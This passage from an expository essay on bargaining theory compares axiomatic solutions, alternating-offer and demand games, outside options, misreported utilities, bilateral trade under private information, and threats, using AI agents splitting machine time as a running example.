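Kapeller and Steinerberger offer a separate argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They imagine a divorcing couple who divide their property by a bargaining rule, except for a vase, which they ask a court to assign at random. The ruling moves the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction. In one of their examples, the Nash solution already gives the first party its best possible payoff, so a ruling can lower that payoff but not raise it. The second party gains about 0.17ε on average, so it has a reason to keep starting disputes. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the average gain is about 0.057ε², which is far smaller when ε is small. Removing the incentive entirely leads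 to a rule that is sometimes inefficient.

### Strong monotonicity

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party can still get less when the other party's options improve. Lifting B's cap reduces A's share from 66.7 hours to 50, even though every earlier agreement remains available. A's principal would therefore prefer B's software to stay limited.

Strong monotonicity requires that adding options never hurt anyone. If S lies inside T and the disagreement point is the same, both parties must get at least as much in T as in S. The egalitarian solution satisfies this axiom, and the double-value version shows why few other rules can. A square with corners (0, 0) and (66.7, 66.7) fits inside the feasible set, and symmetry and weak efficiency select its top corner. Strong monotonicity then requires that both agents get at least 66.7 units in the full set, and no other feasible point gives them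 that much. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended this kind of result to games with many players, where egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones that satisfy some other weak axioms.

Strong monotonicity can require wasting resources. If B could use only 40 of the 100 hours, the egalitarian solution would give each agent 40 and leave 20 unused, because A may not gain more than B. A designer could give A the spare hours, for a 60–40 split. But A would then drop to 50 hours if B's limit were removed, which violates the axiom.

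Strong monotonicity also conflicts with scale invariance. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* describes this conflict as well known, and the capped version gives a short proof. In any triangle whose right angle is at the disagreement point, symmetry, weak efficiency and scale invariance select the midpoint of the sloping side. The capped set lies inside the basic triangle, whose midpoint is (50, 50), so strong monotonicity limits A to 50 hours. It also lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (150, 0) and (0, 75), whose midpoint is (75, 37.5), so B can have at most 37.5. At least 12.5 hours go unused and both agents could have had more, which violates weak efficiency. The same paper shows that the two axioms are compatible in a richer model where the disagreement payoffs depend on who breaks off the talks.

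The next table compares the four rules. For the utilitarian rule, it assumes that ties go to the point closest to equal gains.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weak form only | Yes |
| Individual rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if imposed separately |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
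| IIA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

The utilitarian rule fails individual monotonicity in the same example as the Nash solution. The move from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) raises the total from 1.4 to 1.45, so the rule accepts it.

### Comparing utilities between agents

Apart from scale invariance, the egalitarian solution satisfies the most axioms in the table. But it requires a way to compare one agent's gain with another's, which utilities based on lotteries don't provide.

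For AI agents, this is also a security problem. Suppose B reports that an hour is worth v units to it, while A reports 1. The egalitarian solution gives B 100/(1 + v) hours, so B can get 80 hours by reporting a value of 0.25. Under the utilitarian rule, B gains by exaggerating, since reporting any value above 1 gets it all 100 hours. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give B 50 hours whatever value it reports.

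Designers can avoid this problem if they can measure benefits in a common unit, such as money. However, a rich principal may be willing to pay more for an hour that does less good.

Rachmilevitch defends scale invariance as a principle of fairness. If two people divide a pie, scale invariance and efficiency together imply that one person's share doesn't depend on how intensely the other wants the pie, so neither can take advantage of a partner who happens to have a low willingness to pay.

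The Nash solution doesn't require comparing the players' utilities, but it does produce an exchange rate between them, as in the swap between Bill and Jack. If we convert Jack's utilities at that rate, both gain 12 units, and no other deal has a larger total. The Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules then all select the same deal. John Harsanyi showed in 1959 that a rescaling with this property exists in general. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, questions a standard textbook's statement that the Nash solution involves no comparisons between people. The textbook is right that the rule can be applied without such comparisons, but anyone who defends the result as fair has to explain why this exchange rate is fair.

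Rachmilevitch found another connection between the two groups of rules. If a scale-invariant, continuous rule always gives each party at least the smaller of its egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs, it must be the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a similar relationship to the egalitarian solution and the equal-loss solution, which makes both parties fall equally far short of their best outcomes. In the capped version, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 hours, which is between the 50 from the egalitarian solution and the 75 from the equal-loss solution.

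### Using only the order of preferences

Ordinal invariance, a stricter condition than scale invariance, allows a rule to use only the order in which each agent ranks the outcomes. Such a rule would suit people or language models that can say which of two outcomes they prefer but can't answer reliably about probabilities.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no acceptable rule of this kind exists for two parties. Safra and Samet sketch the proof in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*. We can apply it to the basic version by replacing each of A's utilities u₁ with u₁²/100, and each of B's utilities u₂ with 100 − (100 − u₂)²/100. Both changes preserve the order of preferences, and together they map the triangle onto itself. The equal division of hours moves from (50, 50) to (25, 75).

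The triangle hasn't changed, so the rule must select the same pair of numbers as before. But the agents' rankings haven't changed either, so it must also select the same division of hours. The rule can do both only by selecting a point that the change leaves in place, and there are only four: everything for A, everything for B, no deal, and the infeasible point where each agent gets all 100 hours.

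With three parties, a solution can be efficient and symmetric while depending only on how each party ranks the outcomes. Shapley found that for a disagreement point (a₁, a₂, a₃), exactly one point (x₁, x₂, x₃) puts (a₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, a₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, a₃) all on the frontier. Repeating the construction from each new point leads to such a solution. With two parties, the same procedure jumps back and forth between the disagreement point and the ideal point. Samet and Safra (2005) extended Shapley's construction to larger groups in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players* and found a continuum of such solutions.

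### A mediator that sees only directions

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) describes a mediator for agents who can't or won't report utilities. At each proposed decision, the mediator learns only the direction in which each agent would most like to move. It can estimate this direction by asking the agent whether it prefers nearby decisions to the proposed one.

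They proved that a mediator who knows only the direction each agent wants to move can't always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In their example, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first agent's cost is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they disagree. Both solutions are at x = 1/2. If the first agent's cost is x⁴ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. But the first agent still wants to move towards 0 and the second towards 1, so the mediator can't tell the two problems apart.

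Adding up the two directions doesn't work either, because they cancel out wherever the mediator starts. Gupta and colleagues therefore weight each direction by the distance to that agent's favourite decision. If x is the current proposal, xᵢ* is agent i's favourite and vᵢ(x) is a step of length 1 in its preferred direction, the next proposal is

x + α(|x − x₁*| v₁(x) + |x − x₂*| v₂(x)),

where α sets the size of the step. In the example, the two pulls balance at x = 1/2 for both cost functions. The method is symmetric, and any increasing transformation of an agent's utility leaves the result unchanged. If the costs are smooth and sufficiently curved, it converges to efficient outcomes. It also satisfies IIA if it has only one resting point.

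In one simulation, ten agents chose positions on a plane. When Gupta and colleagues squared the costs of half the agents without changing their preferences, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those agents, while the mediator's result remained balanced. In a second simulation, the mediator chose a shared portfolio of stocks for ten investors, using only comparisons. Its choices were more accurate when it asked more questions, and larger portfolios required more questions.

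The mediator avoids Shapley's result because it uses distances between decisions as well as preferences. But those distances depend on how the designer describes the decision, so the arbitrary choice of scale moves from the agents' utilities to the designer's description. If the designer describes a division of machine time by A's hours, the mediator gives A 50 hours in the basic version. If the designer uses the square of A's hours, the mediator gives A about 71.

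When the decision is a single number, the method averages the two agents' favourites, so an agent can gain by naming a more extreme favourite than its real one. The formula also leaves out the disagreement point, so the mediator would propose 50 hours even if A could get 60 elsewhere, and A would refuse.

### An objection to tossing coins

Peitler criticises the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions for a different reason. When an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two agents, both solutions recommend tossing a coin. But if the arbitrator follows expected utility theory, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results, so the arbitrator can't strictly prefer it to both.

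Peitler turns this into an axiom: if a rule selects an outcome when lotteries are unavailable, that outcome must still be among its selections when lotteries become available. The axiom has no effect on the standard convex problems, so testing it requires versions of the two solutions for problems without lotteries. Suppose either agent can have up to 100 units as long as the other has no more than 20. Without lotteries, the extended Nash solution selects both (100, 20) and (20, 100), and the extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (20, 20). With lotteries, both solutions select only (60, 60), so both violate the axiom.

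Peitler's alternative is the relative utilitarian solution. With the disagreement point at zero, it maximises u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two agents' best payoffs. It is scale-invariant, and it gives each agent 50 hours in the capped version. But in the basic and double-value versions, every full division has the same total, including one that gives a single agent the whole machine.

Peitler replies that fairness requires equal consideration, not equal outcomes. On this view, a coin toss appeals to people because they care about the procedure, because it is a natural way to break ties, or because it prevents a biased arbitrator from choosing a favourite. None of these reasons requires the arbitrator to value randomness in itself.

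The objection is strongest against an arbitrator who claims to choose rationally on behalf of the group. It is weaker against two agents who bargain for themselves, since each can be rational without the pair having a single set of preferences. And in the basic version of Peitler's solution, the tie-breaking rule determines the entire division, which is what the agents were bargaining about.

### When the choice of solution doesn't matter

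These disagreements disappear in some common problems. If A and B can pay each other in the double-value version, B can take all 100 hours, worth 200 units, and pay A 100. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all select this outcome, which also maximizes the total. Payments make the frontier a straight line, along which one agent gains exactly what the other loses.

Zhang's *Axiomatic Characterization of Task Oriented Negotiation* finds the same agreement in problems where two agents can save effort by exchanging tasks, such as parcel deliveries or database queries. A set of tasks takes the same effort whichever agent does it, and doing two sets together never takes more effort than doing them separately. In Zhang's example, the first agent has tasks a and b, which together take 2 units of effort, and the second has b and c, which take 4. One agent could do all three tasks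 with 5 units, which would save 1.

All three solutions divide the saving equally, so the agents' expected costs fall to 1.5 and 3.5. The agents can achieve this with a lottery in which the first does all the work with probability 0.3 and the second does it all otherwise. The agent that started with more work still expects to do more. Zhang shows that the three solutions always coincide in such problems. Every efficient deal has the same total cost, so the frontier is again a straight line, and anything more that one agent saves is lost by the other.

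Without lotteries, the agreement no longer holds. Each efficient deal in the example then gives the whole saving to one agent, so none equalises the gains and all have a Nash product of zero. Zhang suggests choosing the efficient deals that keep the difference in workload as close as possible to the original, which leaves two deals tied here.

The result also depends on the agents having the same costs. If every task cost the second agent twice as much, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would keep the same lottery, but the egalitarian solution would give the first agent two-thirds of a unit instead of half. It gives A more hours in the double-value version for the same reason.

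## What self-interested agents would agree to

Suppose A and B negotiate the division themselves instead of following a rule, and each cares only about its own payoff. Game theorists study this by modeling the negotiating procedure as a game and looking for its equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, which is different from the Nash solution, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibria show which axioms self-interested players' agreements satisfy when nobody imposes those axioms.

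### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein analysed the best-known procedure in 1982. A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes a counter-proposal in the next round, and the two continue taking turns with no time limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by d, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Nash equilibrium alone permits any division in this game. A could plan to insist on 90 hours forever, and if B believed this, B could do no better than accept 10. But suppose B refused and offered A 89 hours. With d = 0.9, getting 90 hours a round later is worth only 81 now, so A would do better to take the 89. Rubinstein excluded such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means each player's strategy must be its best from every point in the negotiation, including points the players never expect to reach.

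Let x be the share that a proposer gets in equilibrium. The game looks the same to whichever agent is proposing, so x is the same for both. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore offers dx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d).

If d = 0.9, A gets 52.6 hours and B gets 47.4, and B accepts at once.

This calculation assumes that there is only one equilibrium share. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof of this by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. Refusing is worth between dm and dM to the responder, so the proposer gets between 1 − dM and 1 − dm. Combining m ≥ 1 − dM with M ≤ 1 − dm gives m ≥ 1/(1 + d) and M ≤ 1/(1 + d). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 +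 d).

Pareto efficiency is a result here, not an assumption. The agents agree immediately and use every hour. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, explains that the proposer keeps everything beyond what the responder could get by waiting, so the proposer wants the total to be as large as possible.

Symmetry does not follow as easily, because a more patient agent gets more. If A's discount factor is d₁ and B's is d₂, A's share as first proposer is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). With d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.8, A gets 71.4 hours. If we swap the two discount factors, A gets 35.7. The feasible set and the disagreement point are symmetric in both cases, so a symmetric rule that uses only those would give each agent 50. An AI agent's patience may reflect its principal's deadline, and few principals will have the same deadline.

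The outcome is even more lopsided if each round costs each agent a fixed fee, such as the price of running a language model. If A's fee is lower, A gets all 100 hours, however small the difference. If B's fee is lower, A gets only as many hours as B's fee is worth, even though A goes first. If the fees are equal and not too large, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the agents waste money by rejecting offers before they settle.

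The proof also requires that offers can vary continuously. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that if players can split a dollar only into whole cents, and d is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They think people rarely weigh delay so finely. But software agents that exchange offers in milliseconds lose almost nothing per round, so a protocol that lets them divide a resource only in whole hours could leave the division undetermined.

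### How haggling leads to the Nash solution

When both agents are equally patient, faster offers reduce the advantage of going first, from about five hours at d = 0.9 to half an hour at d = 0.99. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved a more general result, covering both agents who dislike delay and agents who don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will break down. In both models, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible.

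The breakdown model shows why. Each refusal ends the talks with probability p, which leaves both agents at the disagreement point, here (0, 0). Let (u₁, u₂) be the payoffs A proposes when it is A's turn, and (v₁, v₂) the payoffs B proposes. Each proposal gives the responder exactly what it would expect from refusing:

v₁ = (1 − p)u₁ and u₂ = (1 − p)v₂.

It follows that u₁u₂ = (1 − p)u₁v₂ = v₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. They lie on the Pareto frontier on either side of the point with the largest product, and approach that point as p shrinks.

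Suppose B's utility is the square root of its hours. If p = 0.1, A gets 70.1 hours when it goes first and 63.1 when B does. If p = 0.01, those figures are 67.0 and 66.3. The Nash solution gives A 66.7 hours.

Haggling also supports IIA. In the capped version, B can never get more than 50 useful hours, so with d = 0.9 A needs to offer B only 45 and keeps 55. As d approaches 1, the division approaches the Nash solution of 50–50, not the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 66.7–33.3. A's possible maximum of 100 hours makes no difference, because A can't credibly hold out for it.

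In 1984, Hervé Moulin designed a different procedure, which leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The agents first bid probabilities for the right to make the opening proposal. If the losing bidder refuses that proposal, it makes a final counter-proposal. If the winner accepts, a lottery puts the counter-proposal into effect with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise there is no deal. The loser can counter-propose its own best outcome, so the winner has to offer it a fraction of that outcome equal to the winning bid.

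In the capped version, if the winning bid were 0.5, A would get 75 hours by winning and 50 by losing, so A would bid higher. At 0.8, A would get 60 by winning and 80 by losing. Winning and losing are equally good at a bid of 2/3, where A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein question whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense. Their objection is fair if the auction is used to model a street market, but it matters less to an engineer who can choose the protocol.

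When agents settle because they dislike delay, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks, and the weights depend on the agents' patience. If A's discount factor is 0.9 per minute and B's is 0.8, A's share approaches 67.9 hours whoever goes first, which corresponds to a weight of 0.68. The utilities in this model describe how the agents trade off hours against delay, not how they choose between lotteries. A Nash solution that a designer computes from answers about lotteries therefore predicts the result of haggling only if the agents settle because they fear a breakdown.

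### Simultaneous demands

In the game from Nash's 1953 paper, both agents simultaneously name the payoffs they demand, and neither can make a counter-offer. If the demands are compatible, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, each gets its disagreement payoff.

In the basic version, demands of 80 and 20 are an equilibrium. If B asked for 21, it would get nothing, and if it asked for 19, it would lose an hour. The same reasoning applies to every other efficient split. Disagreement can also be an equilibrium, because if both agents demand all 100 hours, neither gains by lowering only its own demand. So self-interest doesn't guarantee a symmetric or efficient outcome in this game. Crawford argues that bargaining is essentially a coordination problem, in which each side's demand depends on what it expects the other to accept.

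Nash narrowed the equilibria down by making it slightly uncertain which demands are compatible. For example, the machine might have slightly more or fewer than 100 hours. Let q be the probability that the two demands fit, and let r be the drop in q when either agent asks for one more hour. By asking for an extra hour, an agent gains about q hours on average but loses r times its current share. Both agents face the same q and r, so they can both be content only if their shares are equal. At 80–20, if B were content, A would be risking too much and would lower its demand.

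For other feasible sets, the same balance leads to the largest product of gains. Nash showed that as the uncertainty disappears, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution. This result requires the uncertainty to be smooth. If the machine's capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 95 to 105 hours, for example, demands of 80 and 15 are still an equilibrium. A designer therefore can't expect every kind of noise in the system to produce fair divisions.

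John Harsanyi reached the Nash solution from incompatible demands in another way, using a principle that Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930. Suppose that A proposes to split 100 hours 80–20 and B proposes 50–50. If A holds out, it can gain 30 hours but risks the 50 that B has offered. B can also gain 30 hours by holding out, but risks only 20. Under Zeuthen's principle, A should concede because it has more to lose relative to its possible gain. The surviving proposal is always the one with the larger product, here 2,500 against 1,600. The principle is an extra assumption about how rational players behave, since A insisting and B conceding would also be an equilibrium.

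The demand game suits agents that can commit themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people find it hard to make a take-it-or-leave-it position believable. A principal could make one believable more easily by publishing the code of an agent that rejects anything below 70 hours. If both principals do this, the agents get nothing. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, each bargainer learns the penalty for backing down only after making its demand. Deadlock can occur in this model, and a higher penalty doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely.

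Uncommitted agents can also pretend to be committed. In the lecture notes *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, Wolitzky (2024) describes models in which flexible bargainers imitate inflexible ones, so even a small chance that the other side is inflexible has a large effect. Each side waits for the other to give in, much as in a war of attrition.

### What counts as a fallback

In the fallback version of the machine-time example, the Nash solution gave A 60 hours and B 40 because we put A's 20 units into the disagreement point. Whether self-interested agents would reach that division depends on when A gets those 20 units.

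Suppose first that A can use the other machine for as long as the talks last, and that this use would be worth 20 units to A if the talks never ended. Delay now hurts A less. B has to compensate A for giving up this benefit, and they share the remaining 80 hours equally, so A gets 60 hours and B gets 40.

Now suppose A gets the 20 units only if it walks out for good. Whenever A refuses an offer, it can either leave with 20 or make a counter-offer and expect about 50. It would always prefer to stay, so B can ignore any threat to leave, and the outcome is 50–50. If the alternative were worth 70 units, A would leave unless it got at least 70, so B would offer exactly 70 and keep 30.

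The table shows the hours for A and B when the agents are equally patient and exchange offers quickly.

| When A gets its fallback | Fallback worth 20 | Fallback worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| While the talks continue | 60 / 40 | 85 / 15 |
| Only by leaving the talks | 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 |

Economists call the first row's rule "split-the-difference" and the second row's "deal-me-out". Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticise the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs. Deal-me-out predicted the results of their experiment well.

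Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also discuss the case where an outside event can end the talks at random, after which A receives its 20 units. If this risk is the main reason to settle, A's disagreement payoff is 20 and the outcome is 60–40. If the agents also discount the future, A's disagreement payoff is lower. For example, if the discount rate equals the rate at which talks break down, A's disagreement payoff is 10 and it gets 55 hours.

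The deal-me-out result depends on when an agent may leave. In the model behind it, A can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep A from leaving. Shaked found that if an agent can instead leave after the other side refuses its offer, there are many equilibria, and the other side believes the threat "this is my final offer" in only some of them.

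A designer who records every alternative as a disagreement payoff will therefore sometimes predict the wrong division. If A's 20 units are really an outside option, A gains 30 over its alternative and B gains 50, which looks like a violation of symmetry. But the agents have not broken the axiom, because the designer put the disagreement point in the wrong place. Principals will also notice the difference. A's principal could gain ten hours by replacing a one-time offer on another machine with a rental that it can use during the talks. (Principals can also try to worsen the other side's fallback, which raises problems of its own.)

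### Misreported utilities

So far, each agent has known the other's utility function. If a mediator has to ask the agents for their utility functions, they may lie. For instance, the risk-averse B with the square-root utility can get 50 hours instead of 33.3 by claiming to value every hour equally.

Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this incentive in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Kıbrıs (2002) reports in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that an agent's best strategy under the Nash solution is to claim the least risk aversion the mediator will believe, whatever the other agent claims. If the mediator accepts only risk-averse or risk-neutral utility functions, both agents claim linear utility and split a single resource equally.

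B wouldn't gain by going further and claiming to love risk, at least if the mediator can use lotteries. If A reports linear utility, the Nash solution would then be a coin toss for the whole machine. The toss gives B a true expected utility of 5, compared with 7.1 from 50 certain hours and 5.8 from the 33.3 hours it gets by being honest.

The equal split wastes nothing, so it is still efficient. But the outcome no longer depends on the agents' true utilities, and Nash's theory requires that it does. Suppose that B's true utility is linear, at one-tenth of a unit per hour, and that A is the risk-averse one, with utility 100 − (100 − h)²/100 from h hours. The true feasible set is then the same as when A's utility is its hours and B's is the square root of its hours. Yet the equal split gives utilities of (75, 5) in the first case and (50, 7.1) in the second. No rule that depends only on the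 true feasible set and disagreement point could select both.

With several resources, agents can also lie about which ones they prefer, and no single lie is always best. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that, for every rule in a class that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, one possible equilibrium is the outcome of a market in which both agents start with equal budgets.

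Suppose the agents divide 100 hours on a fast machine and 100 on a slow one. A values a fast hour at 3 and a slow hour at 1, while B values both at 1. With honest reports, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 80 fast hours and B the other 20 and all the slow ones. But in one equilibrium, both agents claim to value the two machines equally, and A gets all the fast hours while B gets all the slow ones. A benefits by hiding how much it wants the fast machine. The Nash solution would have given this division even with honest reports, so the designer's choice between the two rules makes no difference in this equilibrium.

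Kıbrıs found that equilibria in which agents report linear utilities lead to such market outcomes more generally, and suggested that a planner could accept only linear reports. Other equilibria can be Pareto inefficient under the agents' true utilities, even though the rule is efficient under the reported ones.

### Trade between strangers

Private information can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller with one item and a buyer who may want it. Suppose A controls a block of machine time that is worth c to A and v to B. Each knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever v is greater than c.

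Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure always achieves this if each party can refuse to take part, each acts in its own interest, and nobody subsidises the deal. Their proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither party would have a reason to lie. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

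Suppose the mediator arranges a trade whenever the reported v exceeds the reported c. If B's report affects the price it pays, B will understate its value, and A will likewise overstate its cost. To prevent this, the mediator could charge B only A's reported cost and pay A the whole of B's reported value. Each party would then receive the full gain from the trade, v − c, so an outsider would have to pay that amount. If negotiations without a trade count as zero, the gain and the subsidy both average 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

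Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure arranges a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. According to *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015), the parties then trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and their average gain is 9/64 instead of 1/6. The parties still get about 84% of the possible gains because the trades they lose are the least valuable ones.

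In a simple procedure that achieves this, both parties name a price, and they trade at the average of the two if B's is at least as high as A's. In one equilibrium, B names 2v/3 + 1/12 and A names 2c/3 + 1/4. If v = 0.8 and c = 0.4, B bids 0.62, A asks 0.52, and they trade at 0.57. But if v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, B bids 0.48 and A asks 0.52, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both. The procedure satisfies individual rationality but not Pareto efficiency.

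The loss depends on what the parties believe. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gains whatever the distributions of values, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had shown only that the guarantee lay between 0.317 and 0.736. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the one-half guarantee to a general class of two-sided markets with multidimensional preferences.

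The theorem also has exceptions. If everyone knows that v is greater than c, any fixed price between their possible ranges works. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another example, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. Relaxing individual rationality can also allow efficient trade. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures without subsidies, but some parties who know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. Principals could accept such a procedure if they made a binding commitment to it before they knew what each deal would be worth to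 them.

The 84% figure assumes that both parties play an equilibrium. Crawford examined bargainers who reason only a step or two ahead. If each party assumes that the other names a price at random, both bargain too aggressively. They trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, and realise only half of the possible gains. If each instead assumes that the other is responding to random prices, both bargain less aggressively and realise over 90% of the gains, which is more than any equilibrium allows. Mistaken beliefs can therefore make bargaining more efficient, but a designer can't rely on agents continuing to hold them. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised.

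When offers alternate, private information can cause delay as well as missed deals. Wolitzky explains that a party may refuse an acceptable offer, hoping to seem harder to satisfy. Field studies of union contracts fit this account: they found more and longer strikes where uncertainty about private information was greater.

Faster communication doesn't necessarily speed up agreement. Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied a bargainer whose loss from waiting is private information and who can choose how long to take before replying. Suppose A thinks B is probably impatient, meaning that each minute of waiting is as bad for B as losing 10 hours of machine time. A demands all 100 hours, and an impatient B accepts. A patient B refuses and stays silent for ten minutes, which for an impatient agent would be as bad as losing all 100 hours. This convinces A that B is patient, and A agrees to take no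 hours. B needs the ten minutes to prove its patience, so the delay would remain even if messages took a millisecond.

### What verified disclosure would change

Failures caused by private information would disappear if agents could prove their preferences to each other. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, A and B could trade at 0.5, as the Nash solution recommends, and gain 0.1 each. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents may have new ways to overcome differences in information, but may also create new differences.

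Agents might disclose their values even without an obligation. If A assumes that a silent buyer has an average value, buyers with low values gain by proving them, since this lowers the price. Silence then suggests a higher value, so buyers with middling values want to prove theirs too. This continues until all buyers except those with the highest value gain by disclosing. The argument holds only if A knows that B can prove its value, because otherwise B might be silent only for lack of proof.

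*NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes one way to make it safe to disclose an idea. A seller has to reveal the idea before a buyer can judge its value, but the buyer might then use it without paying. In the model, AI agents for both sides meet inside secure hardware, examine the idea and divide its value by the Nash solution. The seller's payoff rises with the value revealed, so the seller reveals everything. This result requires agents that are perfectly loyal to their principals and hardware secure enough for an idea of that value.

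The paper describes the seller's fallback as "an outside option or status quo payoff" and includes it in the disagreement point either way. A seller that could get 20% of the value elsewhere therefore receives 60%. But if it could get that 20% only by leaving the talks, the deal-me-out result suggests that equally patient agents would split the value equally. Disclosing preferences doesn't establish which kind of fallback an agent has, make agents equally patient, or prevent them from committing to incompatible demands.

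Disclosure also hurts some agents, such as a risk-averse B that can no longer claim linear utility. B's principal could respond by deploying an agent that really does value every hour equally. Inspectors who examined that agent's code or tested its choices between lotteries would find nothing false, yet the principal would have gained just as much as by lying. To prevent this, inspectors would have to verify the principal's interests as well as the agent's, perhaps from records of what the principal has paid for machine time.

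## Threats and the disagreement point

An agent can gain by worsening the other side's fallback as well as by improving its own. In the basic version of the machine-time example, both agents get 0 without a deal. Suppose A can now impose a loss of 40 units on B if the talks fail, which moves the disagreement point to (0, −40). The Nash solution equalises the gains from that point, so A's share equals B's share plus 40, and the division moves from 50/50 to 70/30. A never carries out the threat, because the agents reach a deal.

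A threat can benefit the agent that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt that agent. If A also lost 10 units in the attack, the disagreement point would be (−10, −40) and A would get 65 hours. With a straight frontier like this one, A gains half the difference between B's loss and its own, so A benefits from any threat that would hurt B more than A.

The other solutions that start from the disagreement point have the same weakness. The egalitarian solution also gives 70/30. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 58.3 hours, or 70 if B can also pay A in money. Under all three rules, avoiding the 40-unit loss counts as part of B's gain from the deal, and B gives up hours in return. The utilitarian rule doesn't use the disagreement point, so threats don't affect it.

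### Choosing threats before bargaining

In his 1953 paper, Nash made the choice of threats part of the game. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) restates the model in two stages. In the first stage, each player independently chooses a threat, the action it will take if they don't agree. The two threats fix the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players receive the Nash solution measured from that point.

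If the threats would leave A with t₁ and B with t₂, A ends up with (100 + t₁ − t₂)/2 hours. A therefore chooses its threat to maximize t₁ − t₂, and B chooses its threat to minimize it. Suppose B can retaliate against A's attack, which would lose A 30 units and B 10. The disagreement point becomes (−30, −50) and the division moves from 70/30 to 60/40. Nash showed that this contest always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same final payoffs.

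If the talks failed, B would have no reason to spend 10 units on revenge, so the model has to assume that players bind themselves to their threats in advance. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) includes such commitments in its definition of a cooperative game, where players can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements.

Reputation can partly replace this kind of commitment. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two players act and make offers in every round, collect payoffs while they bargain, and can sign a binding contract at any time. If both players are fully rational, theory can't predict how they will divide the gains. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is inflexible, as in the models that Wolitzky describes. As that chance approaches zero, a player can guarantee itself almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat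 model by demanding that payoff in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its threat while it waits.

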